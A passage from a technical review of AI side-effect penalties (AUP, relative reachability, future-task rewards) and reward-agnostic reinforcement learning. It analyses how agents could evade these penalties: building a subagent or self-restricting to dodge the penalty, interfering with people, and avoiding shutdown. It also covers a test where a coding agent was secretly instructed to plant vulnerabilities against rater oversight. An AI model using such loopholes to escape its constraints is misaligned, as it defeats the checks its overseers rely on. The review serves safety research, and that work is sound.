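The kind of auxiliary goal clearly mattered. The random projection did nearly as well as the autoencoder on the last two tasks but achieved little on the first two. Part of the reason may be that random projections are similar to one another. Turner and colleagues drew the weights between 0 and 1, so every projection rewards a brighter screen. If the pixels vary independently, any two such projections have a correlation of about 0.75. By comparison, two reward functions from the gridworld experiments have a correlation of zero.

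Using the task reward as the auxiliary reward left side effects at about the same level as with no penalty. In these tasks, the agent's ability to create gray cells is apparently a poor indicator of what has happened to the green ones.

A simpler penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three static tasks where Turner and colleagues compared both side effects and reward. But the agent earned less reward with it in those tasks, and usually earned none in the last task, where cells kept appearing by themselves. AUP let the agent move crates and put them back with little penalty.

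In the gridworlds, a larger set of auxiliary rewards reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, sets of four and eight did no better than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Their description of the experiment suggests that they varied the number of rewards but kept the autoencoder's output to a single number. If so, every auxiliary reward would be that number or a positive multiple of it. The agent would have learned the same goal four or eight times, with different learning errors, and the comparison would not test whether a more diverse set helps.

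Side effects usually increased when the autoencoder produced up to 64 numbers and the auxiliary rewards were built from random combinations of them, probably because these goals were harder for the agent to learn. A richer goal distribution can therefore protect less well if the agent estimates its own abilities poorly.

Protecting options may not explain AUP's success in SafeLife. On two tasks, the agent earned more reward with the penalty than without it, and on the easiest one it learned faster once the penalty began. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted partly as a hint about the task. They also tested agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to rise as they added levels, although AUP's worst setting still beat the unpenalized agent at every number of levels tested.

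### Goals the agent had not prepared for

Avoiding a side effect that the researchers had in mind is only indirect evidence that AUP protects an unknown goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* tests this more directly. Turner and colleagues let an agent act for ten steps in Options or Damage, then revealed a goal and assumed that the agent pursued it perfectly from then on. They scored the agent by adding the reward it had collected for that goal during those steps to the optimal value of the state it had reached. This is the same quantity that is maximized in their theorem about late-arriving goals.

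The AUP agent had 20 auxiliary reward functions, with values drawn uniformly for each state. Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that pursued only the task reward, using 1,000 new random reward functions, the intended goal of finishing the task without the side effect, and the inverse of that goal.

| AUP's result compared with the plain agent | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals on which AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
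| Average difference on random goals | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| Median difference on random goals | +10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the intended goal | +472 | +495 |
| Difference on its inverse | −2 | −20 |

The size of the numbers depends on the discount factor. At 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 250. The intended goal subtracts 2 per step once the side effect has happened, which lowers the discounted total by 500, so nearly all of AUP's advantage on that goal comes from avoiding a permanent loss.

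AUP did only slightly worse than the plain agent on the inverse goal, which rewards the side effect. When the goal arrives, the AUP agent can still push the crate into the corner or bump into the person. It loses about 20 points by waiting ten steps to collect 2 points per step, which matches the result in Damage. The plain agent has no comparable way to undo what it has done. This asymmetry is the best argument for preserving options, and it appears here even though neither goal was in the auxiliary set.

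The results for the random goals are less encouraging. Turner and colleagues drew these goals from the same distribution as the auxiliary rewards, which gave AUP the advantage of a penalty based on the right distribution. AUP still did worse than the plain agent on slightly more than half of them in Damage. Its average improvement was positive only because it sometimes did much better. Turner and colleagues were unsure why Damage differed from Options.

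The person's movement may explain this result. Every combination of positions is a separate state with its own random reward, so the agent can't stay in its highest-reward state while the person keeps pacing. Bumping into the person removes them from the grid. The agent then loses access to many states but can stay permanently in the best one that remains. If rewards are drawn independently at random, this could easily help about as many goals as it hurts. The gains and losses would not balance under a distribution that gave even modest weight to the person's safety.

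Turner and colleagues also removed the absolute value from the penalty, and the agent behaved exactly as before in both worlds. This is odd because the new formula, as written, penalizes the agent for increasing its average ability and rewards it for reducing that ability. The result suggests that these two worlds are too simple to show why AUP works.

The results support a limited form of insensitivity. AUP protected one goal that penalized the side effect while barely hindering a goal that rewarded it. But Turner and colleagues varied only the true goal in this experiment. They didn't repeat it with auxiliary state-indicator goals or with rewards that follow a power law, so the experiment doesn't show how much the auxiliary distribution matters.

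### From random goals to chosen ones

Recent work has mostly adapted AUP rather than repeated the original experiments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an adaptation that kept random rewards, includes a case where protecting the environment was the wrong thing to do. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent learned how well it could pursue random rewards and used those values to penalize side effects.

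With an empty vat in the way, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to more than 99%. When the vat held a trapped person, the agent without a penalty freed them 99% of the time, but only because it broke the vat on its way to the goal. With the penalty, it freed them 0.3% of the time. Random rewards are as likely to favor a trapped person as a free one, so they gave the agent no reason to treat the occupied vat differently. The rescue rate rose to 99.8% only after Tong and colleagues added a separate term that estimated the trapped person's situation. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options.

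*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the shape of the penalty but replaces the random goals with scores the designer chooses. In the main experiment, a coding agent proposes three patches for each of 300 real software issues, and ten smaller language models rate every patch. The penalty adds up how far each model's rating of a patch is from its rating of a minimal fallback patch. A controller raises λ after a harmful patch gets through and lowers it otherwise, so that the rate of harm approaches a chosen target.

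Overman and Bayati secretly told the agent to plant a vulnerability in about half of its most thorough patches. Without oversight, 55% of the deployed patches contained one. Oversight with a 5% target cut that rate to 5.0%, but the agent solved only 14.3% of the issues, compared with 29% without oversight and 12% if it always used the fallback.

The number of raters made little difference to safety. In a related test with the same target, the rate of harm was 7.1% with one rater and 4.7% with ten. The controller compensates for poor ratings, so this result isn't evidence that the goals are correlated. If the raters barely distinguish harmful patches from the fallback, λ rises until the agent chooses the fallback more often. Unlike the original AUP, this safeguard requires someone to find out afterward which patches were harmful. The ratings also use AUP's absolute value, so a patch that the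 raters consider cleaner than the fallback can receive the same penalty as a suspicious one.

Overman and Bayati also compared their controller with ordinary AUP, which keeps the penalty strength λ fixed, in a gridworld where an agent crosses the habitat of eight species. Both methods used the same auxiliary goals, one for harm to each species, so any difference came from λ. In a 70-step run during the crowded season, AUP caused more harm than the controller (88 against 61). In the sparse season it caused less (19 against 55), but spent up to 33 steps in a row waiting. The right penalty strength can therefore change with the environment even if the auxiliary goals stay the same.

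In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi makes AUP one of five objectives in a strict order of priority. Deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible and telling the truth come before AUP, and the task comes last. The proofs assume only that the auxiliary goals are sufficiently different from the other objectives. Because the off-switch has its own objective, its protection doesn't depend on whether the auxiliary goals are sensitive to shutdown.

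### Building a second agent

AUP's penalty measures what the agent itself could do, but an agent might be able to act through something else. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* develops this objection in a gridworld where reaching a blue button earns the task reward and reaching a red button is the only auxiliary goal. Robot parts lie next to the agent.

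While the agent assembles the parts, its shortest route to the red button stays the same, so it incurs no penalty. It programs the new robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the task. Switching the robot on incurs no penalty either, because the agent could still walk to the red button without interference. From then on the agent does nothing, which by definition has no penalty, and the robot can do things that the penalty would have stopped the agent from doing.

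More auxiliary goals would make this harder. The agent would have to program the robot to help or hinder the agent by the right amount for each goal, so that none of the agent's abilities appeared to change. But the robot would only have to do this if the agent started pursuing one of those goals, which it never does. Armstrong accepts that a large auxiliary set creates many constraints, but argues that a capable agent would also have many ways to satisfy them. The robot is worth building even if it only reduces the penalty.

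Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted closes part of the loophole, because doing nothing after building the robot no longer guarantees a zero penalty. But the agent can still stay where it is and send the robot to places where the agent itself would be too close to the red button. Limits on losing ability are harder to evade. If the agent gives its own legs to the robot, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss, unless the robot will still go there on command.

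The agent may not need a second machine. Armstrong argues more generally that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower it by restricting itself. For example, an agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking can pass close to the red button without becoming able to reach it.

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a robust measure would need some notion of responsibility, like the one people use to decide whether parents are to blame when their child breaks a vase. Turner disagreed and pointed out that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. They did work in SafeLife, but SafeLife did not test whether an agent would build a helper to escape its penalty.

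Another possible fix is to drop the random goals and penalize the agent only for becoming better at its own task. However, the agent could still build a helper that made it much more effective, timing the construction so that working on the helper and pausing for a turn had the same value, which would again bring the penalty to zero. This version also would not protect anything outside the task. For example, a laboratory robot whose task is to design viruses could let one escape without becoming any better at designing them.

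Armstrong considers the objection more damaging to AUP than to relative reachability. A helper lets an agent get around a limit on how much power it gains, but the agent must still keep a wide range of states within reach.

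## Reachable states as goals, and the incentive to interfere

AUP preserves an agent's ability to optimize random reward functions, which a designer can't easily interpret. A simpler approach uses goals that a designer can list, where each goal is to reach a particular state. Reversibility, relative reachability and the future-task reward all work this way, but they differ in how they weight the states and which changes they count.

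All three use the same measure of closeness, which Krakovna and colleagues defined in 2018. The reachability of a goal state g from a state s is

R(s; g) = the highest average of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps from s to g. This is the optimal value of a state-indicator goal that ends on arrival.

### Three ways to weight the states

Reversibility puts all the weight on the starting state s₀, so the penalty for being in state s is 1 − R(s; s₀). In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) used this idea to reduce the work of resetting a robot between practice attempts. Their robot learned one policy for the task and another for getting back to the start. The second policy's value function showed when the robot was about to do something irreversible, so it could stop in time.

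Returning to the starting state is a sensible goal in a laboratory, where people want that state back, but it can do damage in a shared workplace. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways of undoing an AI agent's edits to a file, including cases where someone else had changed the file after the agent did. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A procedure that merged the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits unresolved. If the only goal is the original file, the restored copy gets a perfect score, because the version with the other person's edits has no weight.

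Relative reachability gives every state the same weight and counts only losses:

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0), summed over all states g.

Here |S| is the number of states and s′ is the baseline state, which the agent compares its own situation with. The measure does not count states that have become easier to reach. It also considers only the length of a route, so a state one step away counts as close even if that step is disastrous.

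Weighting all states equally can protect one object more than another simply because it has more possible states. Suppose a room contains a box that can stand in ten places and a vase, fixed to a shelf, that is either whole or broken. Pushing the box permanently into a corner puts 90% of the room's states out of reach, while breaking the vase puts only 50% out of reach.

The future-task reward, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, adds up reachability instead of penalizing its loss:

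r(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(g) × R(s; g), summed over all states g.

F(g) is the weight on goal g and equals 1/|S| for every state. β is the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the task is assumed to end at any given step with probability 1 − γ.

They expect such simple goals to cover many complicated ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that needs both. But the formula ignores what caused a change, so the agent loses the same amount of reward whether it destroys something or a person uses it up.

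### When interference pays

Krakovna and colleagues define the incentive to interfere relative to a baseline policy, which describes what happens by default, usually because the agent does nothing. They set the task reward to zero, so that only the reward for future tasks remains. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some other policy then earns more than the baseline from the starting state.

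They illustrate this with a world of two states, which could represent a dish of sushi. In state 0 the dish is on the counter, and in state 1 a person has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the world moves to state 1 and stays there. The agent can also keep the world in state 0 by holding on to the dish.

| Goal | Reachability while the agent holds the dish | Reachability after the meal |
|---|---|---|
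| Uneaten dish, weight F(0) | 1 | 0 |
| Eaten dish, weight F(1) | γ | 1 |

Leaving out the common factor β(1 − γ), each step with the dish in hand earns F(0) + γF(1), and each step after the meal earns F(1). The agent therefore interferes whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1).

At γ = 0.99 with equal weights, keeping the dish has a value of 0.995 and letting the person eat it has a value of 0.5. To prevent interference, the eaten dish must have at least 100 times the weight of the uneaten one, or more than 99% of the total. The ratio is this large because delaying the meal by one step reduces the value of the eaten-dish goal by only 1%, while the meal eliminates the value of the uneaten-dish goal.

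Independent random rewards don't help. If the agent collects a reward of r₀ per step in state 0 and r₁ per step in state 1, the same algebra applies, with F(0) replaced by the average of max(r₀ − r₁, 0) and F(1) by the average of max(r₁ − r₀, 0). These averages are equal under any distribution that treats the two states alike, so the agent keeps the dish.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna linked interference to human autonomy. In a note she added to the interview, she warned that an agent might try to control its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

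### Filtering out goals that were already lost

Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with a second, imaginary agent. At each step, they work out which state s′ the world would be in if the agent had followed the baseline policy from the start. They then imagine the real agent pursuing a goal from s while a reference agent pursues the same goal from s′. The real agent gets credit only once both have arrived. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, the slower agent sets the credit:

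credit for g = min(R(s; g), R(s′; g)).

In the sushi example, the reference agent let the person eat, so it can never reach the state with the uneaten dish. That goal now gives zero credit whatever the real agent does. The other goal gives 1 if the person eats and γ if the agent keeps the dish, so the agent does better by letting the person eat.

For each goal, the credit can't exceed what the reference agent could attain. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets the maximum credit for every goal at every step, and no other policy can do better. This holds for any weights because the argument applies to each goal separately. In a deterministic world, a designer who uses this filter can choose a bad goal distribution without creating an incentive to interfere.

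The filtered reward also leads to the same behavior as relative reachability, because the credit equals R(s′; g) minus the loss that relative reachability penalizes, and R(s′; g) doesn't depend on what the agent does.

A drawback of the filter is that the agent gets no credit for options it creates. The renovated room is an example of this if we add ashes as a sixth possible outcome and assume that doing nothing keeps the carpet.

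| Equal weight on six goals | Keep the carpet | Pull up the carpet | Set fire to the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-task reward without the filter | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Future-task reward with the filter | 3/6 | 0 | 0 |

The reference agent can't make a workshop or a gym, so the filter removes both goals, and the robot has no reason to prefer a bare concrete floor to a fire. With independent random rewards, the fire would still rank lower, as it does when AUP counts only losses.

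A bad default can leave almost no reachable states to serve as goals. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that inaction is a poor baseline for any job that needs continuous control. Continuing to follow the road would work better as a baseline, but the designer would need to know something about driving to choose it.

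### When chance decides what happens by default

Suppose a person comes in and eats the sushi on 10% of days. The agent shouldn't stop the person on those days, and it shouldn't destroy the dish on the others. The filter fails here because it runs the real agent and the reference agent separately, so the person may turn up in one run and not in the other. Ignoring discounting, the average credit for a goal that needs the dish is:

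| The agent's policy | Separate runs | Same chance events in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Stop the person | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Destroy the dish | 0 | 0 |

The agent benefits from stopping the person when its run and the reference agent's run have separate chance events. If the runs share chance events, the incentive disappears, because the reference agent loses the dish on exactly the days when the person would have come. In a simulator, this can be done by reusing the random seed, the number that determines the chance events. Krakovna told AXRP that it is unclear how to do the same in the real world.

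Lindner and colleagues instead suggest comparing probabilities. In chaotic surroundings, any action can change the weather, so an agent that compares its situation with a single alternative course of events would have a reason not to act at all. Averaging over everything outside the agent's control avoids that problem. It also handles the simple sushi case, in which the dish survives with probability 0.9 by default. If only losses count, the agent gains nothing by raising that probability to 1.

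But averages let the agent offset saving the dish on one day by destroying it on another. It could stop the person whenever they come and throw the sushi away on one in nine of the other days. The dish would still survive 90% of the time, so the penalty would be zero.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm and benefit in a way that detects this trade, by comparing each outcome with what a default action would have produced in the same case. Harm is the average shortfall across all cases, with cases that have no shortfall counted as zero, and benefit is the average gain, calculated the same way. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility. If a surviving dish is worth 1, the agent in the example causes a benefit of 0.1 and a harm of 0.1, so the difference in expected utility is zero. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly measures the share of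 individuals who do worse under an action that is better on average. These measures require a model of what would have happened in each individual case, which would be hard to provide for a household robot.

### The open door and the vase

The designer also has to decide when the imaginary inaction begins. The future-task reward compares the world with one where the agent has done nothing since the start. AUP compares it with one where the agent skips only its latest action, and forecasts what would follow. Krakovna et al. (2020) use a trip to the store to show why the choice matters.

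The agent must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. It can prevent this by closing the door behind it. Counting a broken vase as a penalty of 1, the totals are:

| Inaction begins | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0 |
| At the latest step | 1 | 1 |

With the second baseline, the agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast already includes the broken vase. One step later, the open door is part of the default, so leaving it open adds no penalty. Closing it delays the trip and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. Giving the vase more weight wouldn't help, because the total penalty would rise by the same amount whether or not the agent closed the door. If the penalty also counted gains, as AUP's does, saving the vase would increase it.

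Krakovna (2020, posting as Vika) describes a more dangerous version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent driving a car accelerates toward its destination, and the car then keeps moving by default toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent gets the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes, so it has no further reason to stop.

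Starting the comparison at the beginning solves both cases but brings back a problem from the AUP experiments, where an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt. Krakovna now thinks the task reward should prevent this, with the agent rewarded for every step on which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that continuing to reward the agent after the task is finished gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also outweigh the penalty for other side effects.

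For tasks with infrequent rewards, Krakovna suggests a compromise baseline: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since its last reward. This also helps with an agent that never stops working, because a world where it never acted becomes less relevant over time. Krakovna still considered the choice of baseline an open question in 2021. Tong and colleagues used the latest-step baseline in 2025, partly to avoid penalizing the agent repeatedly for a single action.

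### What happened in the gridworlds

The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues separated the effect of the baseline from the effect of the goals. In Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent only has to walk to a goal square. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and AUP's measure. With either inaction baseline, it left the sushi alone almost every time under the same measures, so the baseline caused the interference. In Box, the agent can push a box into a corner or to the right. It avoided the corner under both measures with all three baselines, while a reversibility penalty failed with all three. That penalty failed because it uses only one goal, and the agent can't restore the exact starting state whichever way it pushes the box.

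In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward with and without the filter in Sushi, Box, a room with a vase on the shortest route, and two levels of a puzzle called Soko-coin. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way. Collected coins disappear, so the task itself is irreversible. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

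The first column below gives the average number of interferences per episode, and the others give the average number of side effects.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
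| Future tasks, learned, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward does well in Sushi only by accident. The belt never runs backward, so the agent can never return to the starting state, and the reward is always zero. If the agent could have restored the starting state by saving the dish, the reward would have encouraged it to interfere.

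The filter made no difference outside Sushi, because nothing in the other environments changes without the agent. Sushi is deterministic, so the experiments don't test the filter in the case where the proof fails.

The exact method keeps a separate table of values for every goal, so it ran out of memory on the largest level. The learned method uses a goal-conditioned value function, a single network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value. It reduced side effects by 73% on the smaller Soko-coin level and by 65% on the larger one. The gap between the two methods is partly due to different settings, as well as errors in the network. The learned agents used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that let these agents keep at least 90% of the task reward, while the exact agents had to keep all of it.

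The learned method also used a different goal distribution, drawing its goals from a stored set of 100 states that the agent had encountered. Each time the agent came across a state outside the set, that state had a 1% chance of replacing a stored one. States the agent visited often were therefore more likely to become goals, and states it had never visited had no weight.

This makes the goal distribution depend on the agent's habits. An agent that breaks a vase early in most episodes will mostly store states with a broken vase, which lowers the weight on keeping it whole. The agents explored less as training went on and not at all at the end, so new goals increasingly came from their usual behavior. An agent that never puts flowers in a vase would never store a vase with flowers as a goal, even if its owner wanted one. Krakovna and colleagues did not test how much this matters. A designer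 could reduce the problem by collecting goals from a separate period of exploration, or from records of what people do in the room.

### Whether better weights could replace the baseline

In theory, an agent with the right goal distribution doesn't need a baseline. Turner and colleagues treat the future-task reward as roughly the special case of their theorem about late-arriving goals in which all state-indicator goals have equal weight. Under that theorem, subtracting a baseline never changes the best policy. They admit that choosing a baseline for practical penalties is still "more of an art than a science".

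Their formula also makes the required weights less extreme. The future-task reward counts only what the agent could do later, but a hungry person goes without food while the agent keeps its options open. The theorem includes that cost. Suppose the agent has a chance q of learning the goal at each step, and each goal pays 1 for every step in its state. The agent then keeps the sushi only if

F(0) × [(1 − q) + q/(1 − γ)] > F(1).

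| Expected wait, at γ = 0.99 | Ratio of F(1) to F(0) needed to prevent interference | Share of the weight on the eaten dish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 99% |
| 10 steps | 10.9 | 92% |
| 100 steps | 2.0 | 67% |

An agent that is 95% sure the person wants to eat would leave the sushi alone if it expected to wait ten steps. With the same belief, it would take the sushi under the plain future-task reward.

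To be that sure, the agent would have to learn from what people do. Before anyone comes in, it might reasonably give equal weight to the eaten and the uneaten dish. Once someone sits down and picks up chopsticks, nearly all the weight should move to the eaten dish. The theorem doesn't account for such clues.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) shows another way to learn the weights, by treating a room as evidence about the people who have been living in it. If all the vases are intact, the owner probably took care not to break them, and a basket of apples beside a tree suggests that someone wants apples. But the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues predicts that this method would still cause interference in a changing environment, because it relies on the starting state. An uneaten dish of sushi could look like something its owner was careful to preserve.

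Researchers disagree about how much an agent must know about people's values. Armstrong pointed out that a dead pedestrian is much worse than a pigeon that has flown away. Vika replied that a measure based on options already captures the difference, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options, but agreed that such measures probably need some information about what things mean to people. The example of the box and the vase is a reason to doubt that counting options captures the difference, since the number of states an object affects depends on how it can move, not on how much anyone cares about it. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalized for the total mass of its waste, and so might choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

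Krakovna told AXRP that the right description of the world might solve most of the problem. The states should be as coarse as possible while still distinguishing everything people care about. If the description distinguishes green vases from red ones but ignores the positions of molecules, equal weights might be good enough.

If a pipe bursts while the agent is idle, the flooded room is the default, so the filter removes every goal that needs a dry floor and gives the agent no reason to turn off the water. Good weights could reflect people's preference for dry floors, so that the agent would turn off the water and still leave the sushi alone.

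The filter is safer when the agent is wrong about people. Suppose the agent has read that the person is on a diet and puts 40% of the weight on the uneaten dish. Without the filter, it would take the food away even with an expected wait of 100 steps. With the filter, in a deterministic world, it would let the person eat regardless of what it believed about the diet.

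## Goal distributions in reward-agnostic reinforcement learning

An agent that protects its options has to estimate how well it could pursue each goal, and in a large environment it can only learn this from experience. One way to do so is reward-agnostic training, in which the agent learns about its environment before it receives a reward function, so that it can later optimize many different ones. Here the goal distribution determines which abilities the agent learns, rather than which options it is rewarded for protecting, as in an impact penalty or a future-task reward.

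The agent's learning still limits which options it can protect. If the robot in the renovated room never practices making a nursery, it will estimate its ability to make one at roughly zero, both before and after it pulls up the carpet. A penalty based on the difference between these estimates will then be roughly zero for nurseries, however much weight the designer gave them.

Most work in this field has other aims. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that must perform dozens of tasks without exploring again for each one, and clinical trial data that researchers reanalyze for outcomes nobody specified at the start.

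### Learning values for many goals

The simplest method is the goal-conditioned value function, the single network that Krakovna and colleagues used to compute their learned future-task reward. Its training goals usually come from recorded experience. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) picked a random recorded state, then used that same state as the goal 20% of the time, a later state from the same recording 50% of the time, and a random recorded state the remaining 30%. Here too, only recorded states can become goals.

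Successor features handle goals that depend on several things at once. A short list of numbers, called features, describes each state. For a given policy, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature it will collect. If a reward function is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of those totals.

Suppose the robot describes a finished room by two features, whether it is quiet and whether it has a bed. A policy that makes a quiet bedroom half the time and a quiet study with no bed otherwise averages 1 for quiet and 0.5 for bed. If the owner values quiet at 0.6 and a bed at 0.4, that policy is worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which the robot can calculate without further practice.

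When a new reward function arrives, the agent finds the weights by regression on a sample of states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that ordinary least squares is still the usual method. For an owner who wants only a nursery, the best fit across the five rooms gives the nursery and the bedroom a reward of 1/2 each, because both are quiet and have a bed. For an owner who wants only a gym, the best fit is zero everywhere. A penalty based on these estimates would not count the loss of the nursery as long as a bedroom was still possible, and would never protect the gym.

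Forward-backward representations learn the features and the policies together. A policy's value is the sum, over future states, of each state's reward times the discounted time the policy will spend there. A table of these times would be too large, so the method approximates each entry as the dot product of two short vectors. The forward vector describes the agent's current situation, next action and policy, and the backward vector describes the future state. To turn a new reward function into a code, the agent multiplies each sampled state's backward vector by that state's reward and averages the results.

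Both methods train policies before anyone has specified a goal, so they generate their own goals. They draw a random code z, use it as weights on the features, and train a policy for the resulting reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) calls this "pseudo reward-free" training because the agent does see rewards, but arbitrary ones.

An agent can also misjudge whether it can reach goals it has trained for. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, removed every leftward move from a set of maze recordings and asked for policies that reach two different targets. The standard forward-backward method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither target, while a version that lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions reached both. In related tests, the standard method's predicted values rose as the recordings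 became fewer or poorer, even though the resulting policies performed badly. An option-preserving agent with this fault might take an irreversible action because it wrongly predicted that it could undo it.

### Four ways to draw a reward function

Researchers usually test these agents by their average score on a set of tasks. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proposes training them for that same quantity, using an explicit goal distribution in place of the unknown test tasks:

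average over reward functions r of V(r, π_z), where z = Φ(r).

Here Φ turns a reward function r into a short code z, π_z is the policy the agent follows for that code, and V is the discounted reward the agent collects under r by following π_z. The weights in the goal distribution matter because short codes force different goals to share a policy. If codes could be as long as the reward functions, the agent could store the best policy for each one, and the weights would make no difference.

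Ollivier considers four distributions meant to assume as little as possible.

| Distribution | How it draws a reward function |
|---|---|
| White noise | A separate normally distributed reward for every state |
| Dirichlet | Normally distributed rewards that tend to be similar in states that follow one another |
| Single goal | A reward in one random state and 0 everywhere else |
| Scattered goals | Positive or negative rewards in a few random states |

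White noise is close to the independent random rewards of earlier sections, except that the variance of a state's reward is 1 divided by that state's share of the recorded data. A state that makes up 1% of the data therefore has rewards five times as spread out as those of a state that makes up 25%, so the rarer state is more often the best or worst one to be in. Collecting different data changes the goal distribution even if the designer changes nothing else.

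In the single-goal distribution, a state's chance of being the goal equals its share of the data, and the reward for reaching it is 1 divided by that share. For example, a state with 1% of the data is the goal 1% of the time, with a reward of 100. The probability and reward cancel, so each recorded state contributes as much to the average as it would under equally weighted state-indicator goals. The reward is scaled this way because the chance of hitting one exact point in a continuous space is usually zero. Scattered goals lie between the single-goal and white-noise distributions. With normally distributed weights and suitable scaling, they approach white noise as the number of goals grows.

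The Dirichlet distribution makes a reward function less likely the more it changes between consecutive states. It penalizes the average of

(reward now − reward at the next step)² + α × (reward now)²,

where α is a small positive number. This partly answers the objection that independent rewards treat a white workshop and a blue one as unrelated. If the robot often repaints the workshop, the two colors follow each other in the data and get similar rewards.

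The distribution assumes that states close together in time are worth about the same, which is least true of sudden accidents, such as a vase breaking. Suppose the recordings are ten steps long, the vase breaks halfway through each, and nothing else distinguishes the states. With α = 0.1, the rewards for an intact and a broken vase then have a correlation of 2/3.

### Why the policies don't hedge

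Ollivier proves that, for any goal distribution the designer picks, the best policy for a code is the one that is optimal for the average reward over all goals with that code. Those goals all share one policy, and a fixed policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the time spent there. The policy's average value over the goals therefore equals its value for the average reward.

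For example, suppose a code tells the robot only that the owner wants a quiet room, and 40% of such owners want a bedroom, 30% a study and 30% a nursery. The average reward is 0.4 for a bedroom and 0.3 for a study or a nursery, so the robot should always make a bedroom. Choosing rooms in proportion to demand would please only 34% of owners, rather than 40%. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't make the policy more cautious or varied.

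This is right for an agent that will never learn more about the goal. It also agrees with Turner and colleagues' theorem about late-arriving goals, in which an agent has no reason to keep options open if it has no chance of learning anything new about the goal. A robot that makes bedrooms for everyone may estimate its abilities well enough to compute a penalty, but the training itself doesn't give it a tendency to preserve options.

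Newer work relaxes the assumption that the agent knows its reward before it acts. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), the agent tracks its uncertainty about the reward and chooses actions that help identify it. On standard tests, identifying the reward took a handful of episodes. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) treats the search as a trade-off between trying policies to find reward and using the best one found so far. Both approaches learn the goal through interaction, so an agent could pull up an owner's carpet before learning that the owner wanted to keep it.

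### What successor features assume

Successor-feature agents fit a new reward function with a weighted sum of their features, then optimize the fitted version, ignoring whatever the features can't represent. Ollivier shows that this strategy is the best on average when reward functions are drawn from white noise. The part of the reward that the features can't represent is then independent of the fitted weights and averages to zero, so the average reward given those weights is exactly the fitted reward.

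The strategy can fail badly under other goal distributions. Suppose a single feature has the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for a bedroom, study, nursery, workshop and gym, and every owner wants exactly one of these rooms. Each goal produces a different code, so a robot that knew the goal distribution could identify the room from the code and make it. A successor-feature robot instead chooses the room with the highest product of code and feature value. An owner who wants a study has a negative code, so the bedroom scores highest and the owner gets a bedroom.

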